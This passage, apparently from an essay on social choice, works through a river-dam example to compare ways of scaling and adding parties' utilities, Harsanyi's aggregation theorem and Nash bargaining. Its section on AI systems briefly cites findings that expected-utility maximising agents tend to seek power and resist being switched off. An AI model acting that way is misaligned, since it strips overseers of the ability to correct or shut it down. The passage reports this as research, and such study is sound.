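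A fourth option allows a check. Suppose the townspeople rate a smaller dam at 0.8 by the same method. They should then be indifferent between the smaller dam and a coin toss between the full dam and the canal, since half of 1 plus half of 0.6 is 0.8. If they demand much better odds of getting the full dam, they either made a mistake or have no settled utility function.

People often fail checks like this. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and four in five took the certain 3,000. Offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, about two in three chose the larger prize. No utility function fits anyone who made both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires U(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × U(4,000), and the second requires it to be less.

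In the river case, the convener compared a gamble with a guaranteed canal, so 0.6 is too high if the townspeople overvalue certainty. She could instead ask them to compare an even chance of the canal or an untouched river with a gamble that has probability p of the dam. If the rating is really 0.6, they will be indifferent at p = 0.3. If they are indifferent at p = 0.28, the rating is 0.56, and the agent builds the dam.

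### Why the rows do not add up as they stand

Even perfect answers leave each party's zero and unit open. The zero is harmless, since adding 5 to every number in the village's row raises all three totals equally. The unit can change everything. If we multiply the village's row by k, the totals by head are

- dam: 6,900
- canal: 6,600 + 500k
- river left alone: 1,000k

The agent chooses the dam if k is below 0.6, chooses the canal if k is between 0.6 and 13.2, and leaves the river alone if k is above 13.2. The value of k would not change the villagers' answer to any question about gambles.

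The economist Lionel Robbins denied that observation could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he retold a story about a Brahmin who objected to Bentham's utilitarianism, claiming to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but knew of no experiment that would refute him. He thought political calculations should usually treat people as if they were equal, but that this was an ethical assumption economics could not supply. If he is right, the convener has to choose k and should admit that she is choosing it. Adding the rows as they stand is also a choice, because it sets k at 1.

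John Harsanyi thought that people could make the comparison by imagining themselves in others' places. Suppose the convener will wake tomorrow as a villager with probability q and as a townsperson otherwise, with that person's tastes and way of life, and must choose today between the dam and an untouched river. If she is indifferent when q is 1/4, then one quarter of the villager's loss from the dam balances three quarters of the townsperson's gain, so the loss is three times as large as the gain. If a farmer's unit is the same as a townsperson's, k equals 3 and the canal wins.

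This is close to what people do when they decide which of two friends needs a lift more. But a convener who grew up on a fishing boat may settle on a different q from one who grew up without electricity. Harsanyi assumed that everyone would have the same preferences about being one person or another once they had taken full account of what makes people differ. *Fair Utilitarianism* calls that assumption much disputed. The philosopher John Broome objected that Harsanyi confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. A childhood at sea may cause someone to value fishing, but knowing this does not make a city-dweller value it, or tell her how much a life without it would be worth.

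Broome's own approach, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), starts from judgements about what is better overall. Calling one person's benefit larger than another's may just mean that it counts for more in those judgements. Suppose the convener is sure that a dam which helps three townspeople and ruins one villager would be exactly as good as no dam. That judgement also sets k at 3, and she can use this value in cases where she has no firm view. However, the parties asked for a common agent because they disagree about which outcome is best overall. The approach helps only if they agree on some simple cases, and a town that wants the dam may not agree with the convener's judgement in this one.

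The remaining answer is to adopt a convention that fixes every party's unit in the same way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three purposes for such a convention. It might be meant to describe how strong people's preferences really are. It might correct for a real difference in strength on grounds of fairness, for example to stop one person with enormously strong preferences from deciding everything. Or it might help people reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact to discover. It is hard to believe that any simple formula achieves the first purpose, since it would give equal stakes to a villager facing ruin and a townsperson who would quite like cheaper power. The other two purposes are more modest, and they are enough for parties who want equal influence.

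### Equal range

The river table already uses a convention, because every row runs from 0 to 1. If H is the highest number a party gives any option and L the lowest, the rule replaces U(x) with

(U(x) − L) / (H − L)

and then adds the results. This is relative utilitarianism, and its best-known defence is a theorem. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that the social ranking of dam and canal may depend only on how each party ranks the dam against the canal. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, open with a passage that explains why this condition has to give way. To learn that one person prefers the dam more strongly than another prefers the canal, we have to know how both compare dam and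 canal with other things.

Dhillon and Mertens therefore let parties rank gambles and weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by dropping the requirement that the social ranking ignore how strong preferences are. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets all the resulting conditions. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives the same rule from fewer conditions: a weak independence condition, a requirement that parties' names make no difference, and an extended version of the Pareto principle. Under the extended version, if two separate groups each rank the dam above the canal, the combined group must too.

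The weakened independence condition still leaves a practical problem. Suppose someone adds the option of draining the river. The town and the farmers rate this 0, like an untouched river, but for the villagers it is as far below the dam as an untouched river is above it. Their scale must now extend down to draining, so their ratings become 1 for the untouched river, 0.75 for the canal, 0.5 for the dam and 0 for draining. The dam's total rises to 7,400 and the canal's to 7,350. The dam wins because of an option that nobody wants, and the town's engineers could have proposed that option to get this result.

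Removing an option can do the same. If the agent may no longer leave the river alone, each party has only a favourite and a least favourite, and the dam beats the canal by 6,000 to 4,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any convention of this statistical type can produce circular preferences if it rescales the ratings for each decision. In their example, which applies equally well to people, 40% rank C above B above A, 30% rank A above C above B, and 30% rank B above A above C. With two options at a time, only the number of supporters matters, so B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

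Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set each scale once, over all the decisions that might ever arise. This removes the circularity and lets a decision matter more to one party than to another. The future of the river might take up most of a villager's scale and very little of a townsperson's. But this is much harder, because the convener would have to know how the canal compares with everything else that could happen to each party. They accept this difficulty because they are looking for a standard of correct choice and leave the working procedure for later, but a common agent needs that procedure.

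Equal range also greatly favors people with a single black-and-white concern over people who can imagine both paradise and hell, and a long list of possibilities makes this fault worse. One example is a woman who is unsure which of two moral theories is right. The first treats lying as absolutely wrong, and the second is a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Saving a family of five is worth only about one four-billionth of the utilitarian scale, so the ban on lying wins even if she gives the first theory a probability of just 0.000001%. If we replace the theories with voters, one absolutist outvotes a hundred million utilitarians.

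When the convener averages ratings within a party, she should first scale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, and she should not rescale the average. Suppose a third of the townspeople secretly agree with the villagers. The town's average ratings are then 0.67 for the dam, 0.57 for the canal and 0.33 for the untouched river. Stretching these to run from 0 to 1 would triple the town's influence even though its people are divided.

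### Equal variance

Other conventions use more than the highest and lowest ratings. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli, who both argued that equal range is arbitrary, mentioned two alternatives, one fixing the distance from the average rating to the lowest and the other fixing the distance from the highest to the average. Neither is fair between parties whose ratings mirror each other. Suppose one party rates nine of ten options at 1 and the tenth at 0, while another rates nine at 0 and the tenth at 1. The distance from the average to the highest rating is 0.1 for the first party and 0.9 for the second, so setting these distances equal would give the first party nine times the influence of the second.

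Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend equal variance. If m is the average of a party's n ratings, the variance is

s² = [(U(x₁) − m)² + … + (U(xₙ) − m)²] / n,

and the rule replaces U(x) with (U(x) − m) / s. Statisticians use the same step, the z-score, to compare exam marks from papers of different difficulty.

One argument for giving every party's ratings the same variance is geometrical. A party's ratings of n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A party that rates every option the same lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice, so we can measure influence by distance from the diagonal. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings, so equal influence means equal variance. But the result depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest single difference, the same argument supports equal range, and if we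 add up the differences, it supports a third rule based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but concede that this reason is not conclusive.

Their other argument for equalizing variance adapts the idea of voting power. Let d be the size of the difference between a party's ratings of two options. Giving that party a tiny extra weight w changes the gap between the options' totals by wd. If nobody knows what the others want, the chance that this changes the winner is proportional to wd. When it does, the party gains d, so its expected gain is proportional to wd². Adding d² over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance of the party's ratings, so parties with equal variance expect to gain equally from the same extra weight. Considering only the chance of changing the result would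 mean adding d instead of d², which gives another rule.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that equal variance is the best rule of its kind because it is the only one that both arguments support. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on the problem with them, says that the search for a principled method "in a certain sense" failed. This caution seems right, since each argument needs an extra assumption to single out equal variance. However, the reason to give everyone an equal say is stronger for people than for the moral theories that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly discuss, because, as they acknowledge, only people can be treated unfairly.

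In the river case, the three groups' ratings have nearly the same spread (s is 0.41 for the town, 0.42 for the farmers and 0.41 for the villagers), so equal variance also selects the canal. The farmers and villagers together prefer it by 6,237 points, against the town's 5,840 for the dam. An engineer could make the dam win by listing the canal twice, with the gates painted green in one version and red in the other. The town rates the canal close to the average of its ratings, so a second canal reduces their spread and the rule stretches them. The second canal increases the spread of the farmers' ratings, so the rule shrinks those. The town's preference for the dam rises to 6,721 points, and the farmers' and villagers' combined preference for the canal falls to 6,208.

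*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls a method's immunity to copied options "cloning indifference". Scaling to equal range has this property, since a copy changes neither the highest rating nor the lowest. Scaling to equal variance can have it too if the two canals split the weight of one option, but then someone has to decide which options are copies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight each option by the decision-maker's prior probability of facing it. One person choosing between moral theories has such a prior, at least in principle, but three parties along a river each have their own. The designers would have to impose one, and their choice could determine whether the dam or the canal is chosen.

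### One option in ten thousand

Giving everyone's utilities equal variance can cause a problem when an agent chooses among very many outcomes. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, examines proposals for a powerful AI that takes its goals from billions of people, including one that equalizes variance in this way. Cederborg thinks this proposal sounds reasonable but is deeply problematic, because it gives great influence to people whose wishes concentrate on very few outcomes.

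To see why, take a man who values one option out of n at 1 and all the others at 0. His average rating is 1/n and his variance is (n − 1)/n². After the agent divides his ratings by the square root of that, the gap between his favourite and everything else is

n / √(n − 1),

which is close to √n when n is large. A woman who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a variance of 1/4, so her gap is 2. With 10,000 options, his gap is 100. He therefore outweighs about 50 people like her, even if all of them dislike the one option he wants. With a million options, he outweighs about 500.

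More generally, someone who likes a share f of the options and is indifferent among the rest has a gap of 1/√(f(1 − f)).

| Share of options the person likes | Gap after equal variance | People with a half-and-half taste whom this person matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 | 50 |

A defender could reply that the man gives up any say over the other 9,999 options in exchange for this influence, like a voter who uses a year's votes on one issue. This is a fair trade if his option is seldom available, but an agent that can bring about any of the 10,000 outcomes can always choose it. The two arguments for equal variance don't rule this out, because they average over what other people might want. Once the agent knows what everyone does want, the man can outweigh 50 people whose feelings are at least as strong as his.

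The formula gives the same gap to someone who hates one option in 10,000 and is indifferent among the rest. If that option is her torture, it seems right that she should outweigh 50 people who would mildly enjoy it. Equal variance protects her, but it also gives the man the same power because the formula doesn't distinguish between their cases.

The size of the effect also depends on how the designers count options. Suppose the man wants a statue of himself in the town square. If the list contains one plan with the statue and 9,999 without, his gap is 100. If the designers list every plan twice, once with the statue and once without, he likes half the list and his gap falls to 2, even though he wants the same thing. There is no natural number of real outcomes, since one can always describe them in more detail, so the designers' choice of list determines his influence.

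Equal range would give him the weight of one person however long the list is. The 50 people might still lose if they regard the statue as a small matter on a scale that also includes war and famine, just as the utilitarians lose to the absolutist. Either convention works tolerably well for an agent with a short list of familiar options. When the list is very long, equal range at least avoids giving someone extra weight for wanting something rare.

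### Reporting a false number

Everything so far has assumed that the parties answer honestly. In the river case, the canal's total by head is 3,500 points from the farmers and villagers plus 6,000 times the town's rating, and the dam's total is 6,900. The town can therefore get its dam by reporting a rating for the canal below 3,400/6,000, or about 0.57, which only requires pretending that it would take the gamble at slightly worse odds. Using equal variance barely changes this threshold, which becomes 0.574.

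Fixed scales limit how far a party can exaggerate. Without them, the town could give the dam a million points. But the parties can still exaggerate their ratings between the two ends of the scale. If they all do, the farmers rate the dam 0, the town rates the canal 0, and the villagers rate the canal 1 because they know that the untouched river cannot win. The dam then beats the canal by 6,000 to 4,000, as in an ordinary vote, and the ratings no longer show how strong anyone's preferences are.

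Lying can also backfire. Suppose the village had 7,500 people. With honest reports, the canal would win with 10,350 points. If the town rated the canal 0 to help the dam, the totals would be 6,900 for the dam, 6,750 for the canal and 7,500 for the untouched river. The river would then win, which is the town's worst result. A party that doesn't know the others' numbers takes a risk when it exaggerates. Collecting all the reports before revealing any of them increases that risk, though the town can probably guess how many fishermen live downstream.

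*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no way of scaling utilities is immune to lying if it always gives a Pareto-optimal result and has no dictator. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the classic theorem on the subject in the 1970s. It shows that under any rule that uses no chance and can select any of three or more options, either one party dictates the result or some party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, but the convener would first have to drop one of the three options, and her choice could decide the winner.

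Picking one person at random and doing what she likes best also gives people no reason to lie, because only her top choice counts. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that, even when people report ratings, this is essentially the only method that gives them no reason to lie and never selects an option when everyone prefers another. In the river example, it would give a 60% chance of the dam, 30% of the canal and 10% of no change. The average total is 6,370 points, compared with 7,100 for the canal. The total is lower because the method ignores compromises, and few people's first choice is the option that most would accept.

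Payments can also discourage lying. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed rules under which each party pays for the loss its report causes the others. Suppose each point in the river example is worth $1,000 to the party concerned. If the town lies to get the dam, it gains 2,400 points, but the others lose 2,600. The town would pay $2.6 million for something worth $2.4 million to it, so it does better to tell the truth.

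The same rule also charges honest parties. Without the villagers' report the dam would win, and their report leaves the others 300 points worse off, so the villagers would pay $300,000 to keep half their fishing. The convener can't simply hand the money back, because refunds that depend on the reports would give the parties a new reason to lie. Two parties could also defeat the rule by coordinating their reports. The rule also compares people by what they can pay. If the villagers are so poor that a point is worth less than $600 to them, the dam wins even when everyone is honest.

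## Adding utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

So far the common agent has multiplied each party's utilities by a weight and added the results. It could combine them in other ways, such as multiplying them together or considering only the party that does worst. The usual reason for adding comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He argued that an agent has to add if it treats risk consistently and is indifferent whenever all the parties are.

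An agent that doesn't add utilities can choose an option that every party likes less. Suppose an agent acts for two fishermen and scores every outcome by the utility of the man who does worse. It can give each man a utility of 0.4 for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives one man 1 and the other 0. Both men prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. But one of them always ends up with 0, so the agent scores the toss at 0 and chooses the certain 0.4.

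### What the theorem states

Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a compact version. Each party has preferences over gambles that obey the expected-utility axioms, with utility functions U₁ to Uₙ. The common agent's preferences obey the same axioms, with utility function U. Finally, whenever every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the agent. This last condition is called Pareto indifference. It follows that there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every outcome x,

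U(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + b.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. An agent that always did the opposite of what everyone wanted would satisfy it. Stronger conditions exclude such agents:

| What the agent must respect | Weights that represent it |
|---|---|
| If every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the agent | Any numbers, including negative ones |
| If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the agent | Zero or positive |
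| The same, and if at least one party also strictly prefers the gamble, so does the agent | Positive |

An agent that serves only the town meets the condition in the middle row. It fails the one in the last row, because it would be indifferent to an improvement that benefited only the villagers.

The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* starts from a condition that is harder to reject: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the agent does too. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the agent prefers B. Now mix into A a tiny chance of something that everyone wants. Everyone prefers the improved A to B, so the agent must too, however tiny the chance. The agent therefore can't really have preferred B to the original A. Pareto indifference follows, as long as there is at least one thing that everyone wants more than another.

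### A proof for two parties

If we consider only the town and the farm district, we can draw every gamble as a point on a graph, with the town's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the farmers' on the vertical axis. The dam is at (1, 0.3), the canal at (0.6, 1) and the untouched river at (0, 0). A coin toss between the dam and the canal is halfway between them, at (0.8, 0.65). Gambles among the three options, at all possible odds, fill the triangle between their points.

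1. If two gambles share a point, both parties are indifferent between them, so the agent is too. The agent's utility therefore depends only on the point, and we can picture it as a height above the paper.
2. The agent obeys the expected-utility axioms, so its utility for a coin toss is halfway between its utilities for the two results. Other odds work the same way. Along any straight line between two gambles, the height therefore changes at a constant rate.
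3. The heights at the triangle's three corners fix a flat surface, like a board resting on three posts. Every point inside the triangle is a mixture of the corners, so its height lies on that surface.
4. Suppose a further option lies outside the triangle. Draw a straight line from it through two points inside. Their heights lie on the surface, and because height changes at a constant rate along the line, so does the height of the new option.
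5. The height of a flat surface above the point (u₁, u₂) is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b, which is the weighted sum.

If the agent follows the town's preference whenever the farmers are indifferent, the surface must rise from left to right, so a₁ is positive. By the same argument with the roles swapped, a₂ is positive.

For example, suppose the agent gives the untouched river 0, the dam 0.69 and the canal 0.66. Then b is 0, and the weights must satisfy a₁ + 0.3a₂ = 0.69 and 0.6a₁ + a₂ = 0.66. This gives the town a weight of 0.6 and the farmers a weight of 0.3. The town rates the smaller dam at 0.8. If the farmers rate it at 0.65, both parties are indifferent between the smaller dam and a coin toss between the full dam and the canal. The agent values the toss at 0.675, so it must give the smaller dam 0.675 too, and the weighted sum gives the same value. An agent that raised this to 0.7 because it liked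 compromises would prefer the smaller dam to the toss, which neither party does.

With more parties the drawing needs more dimensions, but the argument is the same. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) uses the general fact that any function that respects mixtures in this way is a linear function plus a constant.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that makes it easier to see why the combined utility function is a sum. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In one coin toss, heads gives both the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of the fruit they like in either toss, so neither person prefers one toss to the other, and the agent must value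 the two tosses equally. If the outcome where both get a coconut has value 0, the value of pleasing both people equals the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

This version assumes that any result for Ann can be combined with any result for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof used the same assumption without stating it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because ethics can consider cases that are merely possible. It fails in the river example, since the town can't have its dam while the village keeps an untouched river. The geometric proof works without the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique.

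### Weights and parties the theorem does not choose

In the river table, 85 times the town's rating, minus 10 times the farmers', plus 82 times the villagers' equals 82 for all three options, so adding any multiple of this combination to the agent's sum changes none of its choices. An agent with weights of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 therefore ranks every gamble on the three options exactly as an agent with weights of about 4,963, 3,122 and 0 does. Nobody could tell from those choices alone whether the agent was counting the village.

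The weights become unique, apart from a common factor, if for each party there are two gambles between which only that party has a preference. Adding a new jetty for the village to the list of options would be enough here. The agent that gives the village no weight would be indifferent to whether the jetty is built.

Even unique weights can be unfair. An agent that gives the town 98% of the weight and the other parties 1% each meets all the conditions in the theorem. Choosing whether to set weights by head or by party requires a further moral premise. Harsanyi used one in a separate theorem, in which an impartial observer ranks the options as if she had an equal chance of being anyone, and this leads to equal weights. Mongin and Pivato point out that an observer who used her own estimates of who she might turn out to be would get unequal weights, and different observers would get different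 sums. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a simpler premise, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone on the same scale, but only if we can compare levels of well-being between people.

The theorem also takes the list of parties as given. Karnofsky (2022), in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, observes that many of the biggest disputes about utilitarianism concern who is on the list, even though this assumption looks innocuous. If the list contains only people alive now, creating new people and making them suffer could increase the sum, as long as everyone alive benefited. People who change a great deal are also a problem. Whether a five-year-old moves abroad or stays at home, the adult she becomes may be glad of it and find the alternative unacceptable, and it is unclear which of these possible adults'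 utilities belongs in the sum.

Mistakes about who is on the list are serious because the sum has no upper limit. If the weights are equal, giving the same benefit to a million people is exactly a million times as good as giving it to one. Karnofsky thinks a large enough group therefore outweighs everything else, as the 20,000 fish did in the river example. He is more inclined to keep the technical assumptions about expected utility than the harmless-sounding ones about who counts and always siding with unanimous preferences.

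### Arrow's theorem and the need for comparable numbers

Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows why the parties can't avoid all this measuring by submitting plain rankings. Arrow required that the group's ranking of dam and canal ignore all other options. He also required that the group's ranking never run in a circle, that it put the dam above the canal whenever every party does, and that no party always get its way. No rule that works for every set of rankings of three or more options meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a ranking that runs in a circle. Utilities can solve the problem because they record how strong each preference is, but only if the rule is also allowed to compare them between parties. Mongin discusses the finding that utilities drawn from gambles are not enough by themselves, since the unit in each row is arbitrary.

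### Utility and welfare

Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi's theorem is a result about numbers and not, as Harsanyi thought, a new foundation for utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up how well people's lives go, whereas the utilities in the theorem only describe choices between gambles.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how utility and well-being can differ. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, which makes her cautious about gambling with it. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total well-being is the same as if one had 10 and the other none. But their utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one. An agent that adds these utilities therefore follows prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism that favours the worse off.

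John Weymark added that even the sum is partly a matter of notation. If we square the numbers in the town's row, they become 1, 0.36 and 0, and the options stay in the same order. If we do this for every party, the same agent now adds up the square roots of the new numbers. Its choices are unchanged, so Weymark saw no moral significance in being able to describe them with a plain sum.

*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) replies by starting with a utilitarian who already ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare. It assumes that she can extend this ranking to gambles while obeying the expected-utility axioms and respecting unanimous preferences. Given some technical conditions, her welfare numbers must then be the parties' utilities, up to a choice of zero and a common unit. Anyone else who accepts the theorem's conditions must maximise a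 weighted sum of those welfare numbers.

Suppose she keeps welfare and utility apart, and the cautious pair can choose between 5 units of welfare each for certain and a coin toss that leaves both with 11 or both with nothing. The toss has the higher expected total, 11 against 10, but both people prefer the certain 5. A utilitarian who maximises expected welfare has to overrule them. Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who wants to keep total welfare, expected utility and respect for unanimity together, but Sen's supporters can still give up one of the three. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen, and they concede that equal weights do not follow.

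The objection matters less to a convener whose task is to act on what the parties prefer. It still affects her sum, because ratings that come from gambles also reflect how cautious the parties are. Suppose the canal would leave the villagers halfway between their best and worst levels of well-being. If they are neutral about risk, they rate it at 0.5. If their utility is instead the square root of their well-being, with the worst level at zero, they rate it at about 0.71. The canal's lead over the dam then rises from 200 points to about 407, only because the villagers dislike risk.

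### A fair coin and a certain winner

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection concerns two people with equal claims to something they cannot divide. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the last fishing licence, and the agent can either give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. Giving it to Ann yields a utility of 1 for her and 0 for Bob, while the toss yields an expected 0.5 for each. Both options add up to 1, so the agent is indifferent, although most people would think the toss fairer.

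Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that the indifference comes from the independence axiom, one of the expected-utility axioms. The axiom implies that if a licence for Ann and a licence for Bob are equally good, no lottery between them can be better than either. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but not for society. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that it applies to society too, and that giving moral value to artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies.

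Suppose the toss is better than simply choosing Ann, and the coin comes up for Ann. The agent can now give her the licence or toss again. If it considers only that choice, tossing is better again, and Ann never gets her licence. The natural reply is that Bob has had his chance, so another toss would cheat Ann. But then losing a fair toss and losing to a favourite are different outcomes, and Bob may rate them differently. If losing fairly is worth 0.1 to him instead of 0, and Ann feels the same, the toss scores 1.1, compared with 1 for simply choosing Ann. This handles the objection well when the parties care about fairness, but not when only an onlooker thinks the toss is fairer.

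Epstein and Segal side with the onlooker. They drop independence and require the agent to prefer an even toss whenever two options are equally good overall but the parties disagree about them. They also require a toss with odds of one to two to be as good as one with odds of two to one. The agent must then maximise a formula that includes products of the parties' expected utilities as well as the utilities themselves. A simple example is

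W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂,

which gives 1 if Ann gets the licence and 1.25 for the toss. This rule still respects unanimous preferences. However, after the coin has fallen it again prefers another toss, unless someone forbids it to reconsider.

Two parties may need a coin toss to reach agreement even if neither cares about fairness. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines two agents who want the universe for different purposes and would otherwise fight, each with a 30% chance of winning. A certain win for one gives the other nothing, so the loser would rather fight. An even toss gives each a 50% chance, so both accept it. Yet an equally weighted sum gives the toss the same value as a certain win for either side. One suggestion in the comments is to toss the coin first and then build an agent that serves the winner. That agent would obey the axioms, but the toss would come from the parties' bargain,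 not from the sum.

### Weights that change with the preferences

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a single set of preferences, so it allows the weights to change when the preferences change. An agent could give the village a weight of 1,000 while the villagers want a quiet river, then cut it to 10 if they start to want something else. Sen objected that a proper foundation for utilitarianism would fix the weights independently of the utility functions that the agent adds.

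Mongin proves a version that does this. It covers rules that rank gambles for every possible set of utility functions, much as Arrow's theorem covers rules for every set of rankings. The ranking must obey the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference, and how the rule ranks two gambles must depend only on the parties' utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes to gamble over, the same weights apply to every set of utility functions, and they are unique up to a common factor. A rule that penalized the villagers for changing their minds would break these conditions, because it would treat the same utilities differently on different occasions.

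This answers Sen's complaint about changing weights, though equal weights still require the further premise that swapping the parties' utility functions makes no difference. The result also requires the parties' utilities to be comparable from the start. Rescaling each party's ratings to run from 0 to 1 breaks Mongin's condition, since the option of draining the river changed how the agent ranked the dam and the canal. So the convener has to settle the parties' scales before she can use his theorem.

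### Should an AI system maximise a sum at all?

AI researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts the mathematics but rejects this use of it. The paper argues that an AI system need not obey the expected-utility axioms, especially the axiom that it can compare any two options.

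The usual argument for the axioms is that other people could exploit an agent that breaks them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a canal and a school, nor between that school and the same canal with a leak. It might trade the canal for the school and then the school for the leaking canal, which leaves it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and Petersen on a simple defence: the agent never accepts an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The agent then keeps the school, and nobody can exploit it. The drawback is that it has to remember its past choices, so two agents with the same preferences and options may act differently. Gustafsson, who co-wrote the fruit proof, has defended principles of rationality that would rule out such differences. But having to remember past choices seems a small drawback for a machine that can easily keep a record.

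Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue in favour of leaving gaps in an agent's preferences. People often can't compare two careers or two forms of society, and an AI system that ranks them anyway may push people towards options they never chose. The researchers also cite results that, for many utility functions, agents that maximise expected utility tend to seek power and avoid being switched off. An agent with no preference between being in use and being shut down would have less reason to resist.

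Their objections to the sum itself are partly practical. Computing the best plan for everyone may be impossible, and a company that could build such a system would have little incentive to make it impartial. The ratings may also measure the wrong thing. For example, if most of the people who label a system's training data don't notice a form of discrimination, averaging their judgements produces a system that misses it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system. A standard might let authors veto the copying of their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

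The LessWrong post defends the sum by arguing that an agent that obeys the axioms but maximises something else can end up going against a preference that everyone shares, as the agent with the two fishermen did. Requiring the agent to follow unanimous preferences would prevent this, but the agent would then break the axioms. In reply to critics who worry about inequality or about one person with enormous utilities, the post argues that people's dislike of risk already makes the sum favour some equality, and that a small weight can limit that person's influence.

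This defence is weaker than it looks. Someone who minds that one of the fishermen ends up with nothing may be willing to overrule them both, and some philosophers respect unanimity about outcomes that are certain but not about gambles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept the theorem in full because they give up the axioms. But many of their practical objections concern a single AI system that plans for all of humanity, and these have little force against an agent that adds up three rows for a river commission. Negotiated standards also leave some choices open. If the parties agree that no project may wipe out a village's fishing, that rules out the dam, but the choice between the canal and the untouched river remains.

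Their point about missing comparisons does apply to the river. Suppose the villagers can say only that the canal is worth somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5 to them. As with the two guardians, the lower figure favors the town's dam and the higher one favors the canal. An agent that must have complete preferences will pick a number for the villagers and build accordingly, while one that can leave the gap open will go back and ask them. Asking is better if the villagers have time to think it over, but it does not help if the dam's builders need an answer by spring.

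## Setting the terms by bargaining

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. A convener can set them from a moral premise, such as equal weight for each person, but the parties may not trust her premise or how she scales their utilities. They can instead negotiate over what the agent will do. If no party can gain from changing a deal without another losing, the deal corresponds to some set of weights, so the parties can settle the weights without debating them. They can also avoid deciding whose unit of utility is larger. But the result depends heavily on what each party would get if the talks failed.

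### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. They are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, they know each other's preferences, and they may agree to a gamble. If u₁ and u₂ are their utilities under a deal, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities if the talks fail, Nash's solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

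Suppose that only the town and the farm district negotiate, and that nobody touches the river if they fail to agree. Both rate that outcome 0. The dam scores 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 and the canal 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. No gamble between the two projects scores higher than the canal, so they build the canal.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four conditions that only Nash's rule satisfies:

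- The deal is Pareto-optimal.
- If the parties are in mirror-image positions, they do equally well.
- Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function doesn't change the deal.
- If the parties would choose a deal from a long list, they still choose it after someone strikes other options off the list.

Because of the third condition, the convener no longer has to decide how large the village's unit is. Multiplying a party's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the winner stays the same.

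The proof works by rescaling:

1. Divide the town's utilities by 0.6. The canal is now worth 1 to each party, and the dam is worth 1.67 to the town and 0.3 to the farmers.
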